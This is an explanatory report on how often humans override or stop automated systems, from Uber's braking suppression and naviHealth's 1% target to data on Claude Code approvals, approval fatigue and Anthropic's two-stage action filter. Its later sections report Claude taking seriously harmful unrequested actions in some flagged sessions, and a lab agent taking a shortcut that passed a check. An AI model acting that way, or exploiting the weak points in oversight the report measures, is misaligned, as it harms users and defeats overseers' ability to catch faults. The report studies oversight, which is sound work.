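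The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly and lacking measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Did Uber want smoother rides?

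The NTSB found that Uber used action suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB did not mention pressure from managers for a comfortable ride in any of its findings.

The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018) mentioned reports that Uber was concerned about the high number of false positives. Streetsblog California (2018) cited an article in The Information that relied on two anonymous sources at Uber. Other press accounts that year, also based partly on unnamed employees, described pressure to give Uber's chief executive a smooth demonstration ride.

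Those accounts may be right, since a comfortable ride and fewer false alarms both require less sudden braking. But Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so it had no everyday customers to please when the crash happened. An engineer could also have wanted the suppression purely for safety, because a car that brakes suddenly for no reason can cause a crash.

The reported reason for disabling Volvo's braking also changed as more evidence came out. Fortune (2018), covering the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber had disabled it to reduce erratic behaviour. The final report instead attributes this to a conflict between the two systems, and links the fear of false alarms to Uber's own software. Readers who know only the early coverage may therefore think Uber turned off a working safety system just because it braked too often.

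### Who was held responsible

The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

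The criminal case therefore ended with the conviction of the operator, who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. No one faced criminal punishment for designing the software to wait. The operator's own conduct was bad enough to explain the charge. But the outcome also shows that when a company treats an overseer as its last safeguard, that person can be held responsible when the car fails to stop, even if engineers tuned it to stop less often.

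### When waiting can make sense

Hard braking is dangerous if the driver behind can't react in time. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard to a stop, the second avoids hitting the first only if its driver reacts within the time gap between them. A driver following one second behind has one second to react, and when the car in front brakes because of a false detection, that driver has no visible reason to expect it to stop.

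Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This is consistent with unexpected braking, but the NTSB did not attribute these collisions to needless braking, and cars also get hit from behind while waiting at traffic lights. More recently, Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported injuries to test drivers from hard braking, which can hurt people inside the car whether or not the braking is needed.

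The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to make errors, but objected that Uber had removed or weakened so many other protections. A pause to gather evidence is worthwhile if it prevents enough needless stops and something else limits the harm when the danger is real. Without knowing how often Uber's software detected emergencies that weren't there, we can't calculate whether a one-second pause was too long.

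Several safeguards would have made the pause easier to defend. The car could have alerted the operator when the pause began, although frequent false alerts might eventually have led the operator to ignore them. It could have braked gently while it checked the hazard, which would have startled drivers behind it less than an emergency stop. After the one-second pause, it could have braked as hard as possible even if it could no longer avoid a collision. Volvo's system could have provided an independent check, and a second operator or live monitoring could have kept the first operator's attention on the road.

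Driving more slowly would also have helped. At 25 mph, a car could wait one second, brake at Uber's maximum and stop in about 20 metres, if the brakes then reached full force immediately. That is slightly less than the distance available at Tempe when the software recognised the emergency.

Uber adopted several of these measures when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the speed to 25 mph. It also shortened the suppression period in stages before removing it, and let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false detections. That suggests the suppression period may have become unnecessary, but by then Uber was testing improved software on a one-mile loop, so the result may not apply to faster roads.

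### When a takeover looks like a failure

Uber's suppression made the car less likely to stop, and a published statistic might make a car's human driver less likely to stop it. From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars to report "disengagements" each year. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined these as occasions when the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025.

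The number of disengagements depends on how willing the drivers are to step in as well as on the software, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean the software is good. Suppose two companies test identical software over the same distance on the same roads. If one company's drivers are cautious and the other's wait until they are nearly certain that something is wrong, the second company would probably record fewer disengagements.

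| | Cautious drivers | Reluctant drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous errors by the software | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the drivers stopped | 18 | 10 |
| Needless takeovers | 182 | 10 |
| Total takeovers | 200 | 20 |
| Miles per takeover | 500 | 5,000 |
| Errors the drivers missed | 2 | 10 |

In this hypothetical example, the company with reluctant drivers looks ten times better, although its drivers miss five times as many dangerous errors. A company could improve its score by fixing its software, but also by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Counting reactor shutdowns creates a similar temptation, but that count also includes automatic shutdowns. When a driver doesn't take over, the car's error may not be counted unless the car hits something.

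Companies had reason to dislike disengagement reports even if the reports never discouraged a takeover. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says stakeholders wanted a measure that avoided burdensome reporting of routine events with no bearing on safety. In an earlier statement supporting the change, the department concluded that disengagement reports, which included precautionary takeovers, "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

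This is a good reason not to rank companies by disengagements. It doesn't show that drivers held back from taking over to protect their employer's score. To test that, researchers could compare the same company's drivers on similar roads in places with and without public reporting, and use recordings to look for moments when drivers should have taken over but didn't.

### What California requires in 2026

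California approved new rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state is phasing in reports on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles in place of the disengagement reports.

A takeover now counts as a system failure only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the software from driving reliably. Taking over as a precaution no longer worsens the company's record, which removes much of the incentive to hold back. But the company now has more discretion in judging what went wrong.

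The Tempe crash shows why this could be difficult. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the braking suppression worked as Uber had designed it. If an attentive operator had taken over in time, the takeover would have counted as a disengagement under California's old rules. Under the new rules, a company might argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a failure broadly enough to include degraded performance, so a regulator could reasonably disagree, but only if it knew about the case.

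The hard-braking reports count stops by the car itself. A company must report when a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. The company must state what kind of object triggered the braking, or that the software recognised no object. The report also includes the distance to the object and how fast the car was approaching it.

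These details make the figure much more useful than a bare count because they help readers distinguish braking for a pedestrian from braking for nothing. Still, companies must include the past year's hard-braking events when they apply to test cars without a driver. If officials or the public counted every event against the company, engineers would again have a reason to make their cars brake less often. They could delay braking, as Uber did, or keep it just below the reporting limit. The reports would be safer to use alongside evidence of collisions and failures to brake.

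For driverless cars, companies must also file a monthly report on vehicles that became immobilised. It covers how long each car was stopped, how someone moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. Companies do not have to report why the car stopped, so a car that stopped because of a dangerous fault could look the same in the records as one that stopped for no good reason.

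### Complaints in both directions

Critics now fault driverless fleets both for stopping and for not stopping. Waymo's cars blocked flooded streets in San Francisco, and cars that block a road can delay ambulances and fire engines. California's new rules let emergency officials close an area to automated cars, and companies must tell their cars to leave it within two minutes.

In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo had already recalled its software to fix the problem, but NHTSA said most of the reported incidents happened after the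 company finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

Another recall in June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis that could drive past closed ramps into construction sites. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that this had happened several times.

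A car that stopped for every parked bus would rarely pass one illegally, but it would block a lot of traffic. A fleet can have both problems, because its software may make cars stop too often for water and not often enough for buses. The best remedy is then to improve how the software recognises each situation, since making the cars brake more or less often everywhere would worsen one of the problems.

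Regulators can't tell from the complaints which error is more common. A stalled car annoys everyone behind it, while needless braking on an empty road may bother only the passenger, and a car that passes a closed ramp may go unnoticed if nobody is working there. To compare the errors, regulators would need to know how often cars met each situation and how often they handled it badly. California's monthly mileage reports provide part of this information, but miles driven on empty roads don't show whether a car will stop for a school bus.

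## Are workers penalised for overriding AI?

Some workers say their employers punish them for overriding AI. In the best-documented case, internal documents from an American health insurer show that managers measured how closely staff followed a computer's predictions. The company denies disciplining anyone for departing from them.

An employer can discourage overrides by penalising a worker for a particular override, by setting a target that limits departures from the system overall, or by making every override more work, for example by requiring a written reason. A target may still leave workers free to override the system in any one case, and requiring a written reason may involve no punishment at all.

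### A target of less than 1%

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages the care of older people who have left hospital but aren't ready to go home. Its patients have Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme. An algorithm called nH Predict compares each patient with a database of six million others and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home.

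Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained a document listing one case manager's goals for 2023. The goals included keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, compared with 3% the year before. A presentation for a larger group of employees had the same target and case managers' monthly results against it.

The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay a total of 101, so one patient could stay much longer than predicted if others left early. But the allowance was small. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man whom the algorithm allotted 17 days. If all 27 had been allotted 17 days, the case manager could have exceeded their total of 459 days by less than five. Under the 2022 target, the allowance would have been almost 14 days.

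The tightening may have been less drastic than it appears. The 2023 target counted short stays, in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays. Counting them lowers the total, which leaves more room for long stays.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager at naviHealth, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal doesn't show whether someone would have been fired for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

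Others described milder pressure. Managers asked why patients had not left on time and whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Case managers also said that naviHealth's doctors turned down most requests for extensions. Some may have stopped asking because they expected a refusal rather than because they feared punishment.

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so. A spokesperson said the target was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into why employees missed it but did not judge them on it alone. The company did not dispute that the target existed, and even by its account, a case manager who gave several patients more time could expect questions from a supervisor.

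### What the lawsuit has established

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth on November 14, 2023, the day Ross and Herman reported the 1% target. The *Complaint* (2023) alleges that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. It repeats much of Ross and Herman's reporting, so it may not be an independent source.

In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law pre-empted them. The families can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its written terms, under which clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

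*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for claims for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth began handling these claims for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. We would expect this rise if staff had little freedom to depart from the algorithm, but it doesn't show why they followed it. The Senate investigation also covered other automated tools.

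UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, its term for the case managers, can approve care but not deny it. It says that only its roughly 122 medical directors, who are doctors, can deny care, and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. It therefore considers the coordinators' performance measures irrelevant to the case.

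That argument leaves out coordinators' influence on denials. Coordinators can approve more days themselves, or refer the case to a medical director if they doubt that the patient still qualifies. Pressure on coordinators could therefore lead to more referrals, and probably more denials, even if every doctor decided independently.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and the medical directors who make such recommendations. Records from before and after the tool was introduced could show whether discipline changed. But informal pressure may not appear in them, since UnitedHealth said that personnel files exclude managers' notes and may or may not record informal reprimands.

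No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the paragraph that alleges discipline. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for asking the court to treat the case as a class action, and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) later gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines, so the trial may be delayed. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar class action (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

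Potter also explains the widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to the complaint, about 90% of denials were overturned on appeal, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

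### Did Polish clerks agree with the computer?

The Polish algorithm for sorting job seekers had an unusually low override rate. Research for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed 0.58% of the categories the computer assigned. The reasons they rarely did so included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

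Clerks interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. The total determined the person's profile. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. The system excluded about a third of unemployed people from most programmes and gave them no way to appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

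An override rate of 0.58% would be reasonable if the computer were nearly always right. Assuming every change corrected an error, the clerks would have caught 58% of the errors if 1% of the profiles were wrong, but less than 6% if 10% were wrong.

Nobody knows the true error rate, but there is good reason to think it was well above 1%. *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the system used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and relied on a formula adjusted to fit prior assumptions rather than the results of analysis. A clerk who knew this should have doubted many profiles.

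Most clerks probably didn't know the scoring rules, because the government kept them secret. They might sincerely have accepted a bad profile, especially if they thought the computer was objective. With only three profiles to choose from, a clerk might also have found the assigned one good enough without thinking it was the best.

Seeing a computer's answer can also change what people think. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. These radiologists had no reason to fear a supervisor, so persuasion alone can lead people to follow a bad recommendation.

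The 0.58% figure could also understate how often clerks disagreed with the system. HIIG reports that unemployed people tried to game it. Clerks entered the answers, so a clerk who disliked the likely result could have changed an answer without an override appearing in the statistics.

Researchers could have separated these explanations by asking clerks to choose a profile before seeing the computer's and to give their private opinion afterwards. Clerks who changed their minds would have been persuaded, while those who still disagreed but left the computer's profile alone would have had another reason, such as fear, lack of time or the difficulty of making a change. *How context matters* (2025) makes a related case for studying the policies and organisations around frontline staff as well as the limits of their thinking.

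### When a nurse disagrees with an alert

*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California. An alert warned that one of her patients might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was wrong because leukaemia could explain the blood count that had triggered it. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but she could be disciplined if she was wrong. She took the blood sample the protocol required.

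The same article cited a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, an American union. In the survey, 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So about 7% of all the nurses surveyed reported an algorithm they disagreed with and could not override. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and its respondents may not be typical of nurses.

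A hospital can have a good reason to make such overrides difficult. Following a false sepsis alert leads to an unnecessary blood test, but overriding a true one could kill the patient. The hospital can therefore reasonably require strong evidence before a nurse dismisses an alert, but it has less reason to punish a nurse who had that evidence and turned out to be wrong.

Doctors seem to have much more freedom to override computers. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Most of those alerts came from simple rules, not AI, and many were irrelevant to the patient. But the figures show that a computer's warning alone doesn't make professionals obey, and doctors worry more about being sued than about the warning itself.

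### What mock jurors think

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

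| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The same, with information on how often the AI's findings were wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI fared considerably worse than those who had worked without one. Radiologists who had agreed with a mistaken AI fared little or no better than those who had worked without one, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

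Participants became much more forgiving about the missed brain bleed when they learned how often the AI's findings were wrong. They could then see that radiologists have to dismiss many of its findings. The same information made little difference in the cancer case. A hospital that keeps good records of false warnings may therefore protect some of its staff, but it can't count on this.

The experiment shows how people judge an override that was wrong and harmed a patient. It doesn't show how they judge overrides in general, because a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false finding seldom ends up in court. Outcome bias may also have made the override look less reasonable than it did at the time.

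Mock jurors don't always favour doctors who follow an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving advice from an AI, and whose patient was then harmed. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care and whether the doctor followed it. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but doctors gained no similar advantage from rejecting advice to give unusual care.

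In both experiments, people answered alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together. Neither experiment measured whether doctors override AI less often because they expect jurors to react this way.

### When overrides make decisions worse

Employers have evidence that workers often override good recommendations. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire anyone. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often chose a yellow applicant over an available green one had employees who left sooner.

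Where the researchers had data on productivity, they found no sign that managers were knowingly accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers. They concluded that companies could improve hiring by limiting managers' discretion.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a computer's decisions about which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, for which the computer had less past data, but lowered it for older products.

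Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

These results support limiting some overrides, but not applying the same limit to everyone. A cap on all the judges would prevent many bad overrides, but it would also block the judges who improve on the algorithm. An employer could instead restrict overrides where staff have a poor record, and allow more of them for people or kinds of case with a good record. To do this, it would have to compare the results of overrides with what would have happened if staff had followed the system's recommendations.

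The system also has to predict the right thing. The companies in the hiring study wanted employees to stay longer, and could check how long each one stayed. nH Predict estimates a patient's stay from the stays of similar patients, which isn't the same as how much care the patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that stays also depend on family support and what people can afford. naviHealth had published no studies of how well the algorithm performed.

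UnitedHealth had a legitimate reason to question long stays. For decades, nursing homes had made money by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes without a medical need. One former care coordinator supported the algorithm because patients generally want to go home and are less likely to catch infections there. These are good reasons to review long stays, but they do little to justify expecting the length of a stay to be within 1% of a prediction.

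### How penalties, targets and paperwork differ

Even without punishment, paperwork can raise the stopping threshold. The overseer in the earlier worked example rated the expected blame for a miss at 3. If the employer promises not to punish needless overrides but requires a form after every override, and the overseer rates the burden of the form at 1, the threshold is 1/3, or 33%. If a needless override also brings the original reprimand, the threshold is 67%, up from 50% without the form.

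An override target doesn't constrain workers until they near the limit. Suppose a worker may override five recommendations a month. If three are bad, the worker can reject them all. If a faulty update produces twelve bad ones, at least seven will stand unless the worker exceeds the limit. The target therefore does the most damage when the system gets worse and overrides matter most.

The naviHealth documents show that a target existed, but it limited extra days rather than overrides. Former employees said they were scrutinised when they departed from the algorithm, though they described no fixed penalty for each departure. The Polish clerks' fears and Beebe's account concern individual overrides but don't show how often anyone was punished. The jury experiments provide better evidence of a penalty for a single override, although a court would impose that penalty, not an employer.

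Researchers can more easily measure the effect of making overrides difficult. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the usual checks by pharmacists or to a computer alert that was very difficult to override. The alert appeared when they ordered two drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding if taken together. Clinicians dropped the order in 57% of cases with the alert and 14% without it. But the alert also prevented justified overrides, and the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

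A lighter requirement, such as a supervisor's approval, may do less harm. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse and neglect using a computer's risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call, which they could show the supervisor. Asking for approval took effort, but it also let them share responsibility for the override.

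## How often do people stop AI agents?

An AI agent such as Claude Code acts on its own decisions, whereas an insurer's algorithm or a hospital alert makes a recommendation and staff decide what to do with it. The person using the agent is often the only one overseeing it. Records of use show that these people approve nearly everything an agent proposes, but it is much harder to tell how many of those actions they should have stopped.

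### What users approve

Claude Code prompts users to approve or reject each action, but they can also approve a type of command once and not be asked about it again. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python code allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

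When prompts do appear, users approve 97% of them, compared with 93% in an earlier figure from Anthropic. The agents, the users and the commands that still trigger a prompt may all have changed, so the difference doesn't show that people became less careful.

Suppose an agent asks for permission to run 10,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. A user who rejects 300 commands has a 97% approval rate whether those 300 include all ten dangerous ones or none. An ideal user would reject only the dangerous commands and approve 99.9%, while a user who approved everything without reading it would have a 100% approval rate. So a high approval rate can mean that the agent behaves well, that the user has stopped reading, or both.

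Anthropic suspects that many users click through reflexively. It points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are able to say no. But a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and a single command gives them less to disagree with. Users who have studied the plan may also see less need to check each step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

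### A dangerous command among harmless ones

An experiment can avoid this problem because the researchers know which command the user should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for, and approving the command did no harm.

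Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command they were shown. Anthropic's automated filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught just six that the filter let through, so combining the two would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached the 50th may have been less careful from the start. Testers had no files of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish quickly, so developers working on their own projects could well catch more. Testers also had no manager to criticise them for a needless rejection, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain the low catch rate.

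Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the filter, Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Moving the decision to a filter

Engineers who build such a filter also have to choose a stopping threshold. Anthropic's filter has two stages. In tests on real actions by the company's staff, a fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of only the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a small set of 52 real cases.

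If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second check prevents about 810 needless blocks for every 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile unless a miss does nearly 800 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block usually does little harm, because Claude looks for another way to do the job. Claude Code returns to asking the user only after the filter has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

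People who use the filter will therefore reject fewer commands because the program sends them fewer to review. A drop in human stops would not by itself show that they had become less willing to stop an agent.

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Users can also interrupt an agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

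People who let an agent run have to interrupt it to stop it, which people who approve each command in advance rarely need to do. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they shift from checking every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

This change could produce the whole increase even if nobody became more vigilant. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve commands one at a time and 21% when they let the agent run freely. If the share of sessions running freely rose from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

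A gap that wide seems unlikely, so other factors probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, in which case the two groups contain different kinds of people.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, concluding from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

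Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic does not list preventing harm among the common reasons. The interruption rate, like the rejection rate, therefore doesn't measure how often people catch faults.

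Claude also pauses to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. Each pause gives users a chance to stop the work even if they haven't noticed a problem. But Claude may ask at the wrong moments, and a user who trusts it to ask may watch less closely between questions.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so in most cases people had some chance of correcting a mistake later.

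### What researchers saw in a biology lab

An overseer who reads everything may still have no reason to step in. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology lab that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, lets the agent run without watching it continuously, and examines the results and logs afterwards.

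In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

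The lead researcher described another error that would be easy to overlook because the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can attach every label to the wrong frame of a video.

Reading AI agents' full logs is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

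Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. This is their opinion, but the fly task supports it, because someone watching for a strange result would have seen nothing wrong. The fieldwork can't show how often people fail to stop an agent, because the team's job was to find errors afterwards, and nobody was deciding whether to halt a run.

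### What Amazon's security leadership thinks

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, believes that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it.

Brandwine gave no figures, so his view is an opinion about how people behave. He compared approving agents to answering hospital alarms, where the evidence of fatigue is more mixed than he suggested. His view still deserves some weight because he works at a company that uses many agents, and Anthropic's test gives it some support.

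Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, introduced measures including mandatory peer review after an outage in December 2025, according to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*. The newspaper reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the outage. AWS denied this and told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, unless users change the settings.

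Brandwine was talking about rapid approvals, one after another. A colleague who reviews a finished change makes one considered decision, so peer review doesn't necessarily contradict Brandwine's point.

The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes Brandwine's alternative, which is to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. This could encourage people to stop a misbehaving agent, since they would have to answer for the damage. But severe consequences could also lead them to hide mistakes, as some JR West drivers did.

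### When more reviews let more danger through

If reviewers do tire, asking them about every action might be less safe than asking about some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions to block. In the model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, sends actions that reach a chosen score to a human reviewer and lets the others go ahead.

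The human reviewer in the model is a formula. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity, C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one falls to 50% at the 50th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the score at which the guard escalates and counted the dangerous actions that passed.

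| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy escalates 80 of the 125 actions. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions (42%) then pass, versus about 47 if the reviewer sees everything. The 83 include the 52 actions that needed a person's approval, some of which an alert reviewer might rightly have allowed, so the 42% is not the share of disasters that would happen.

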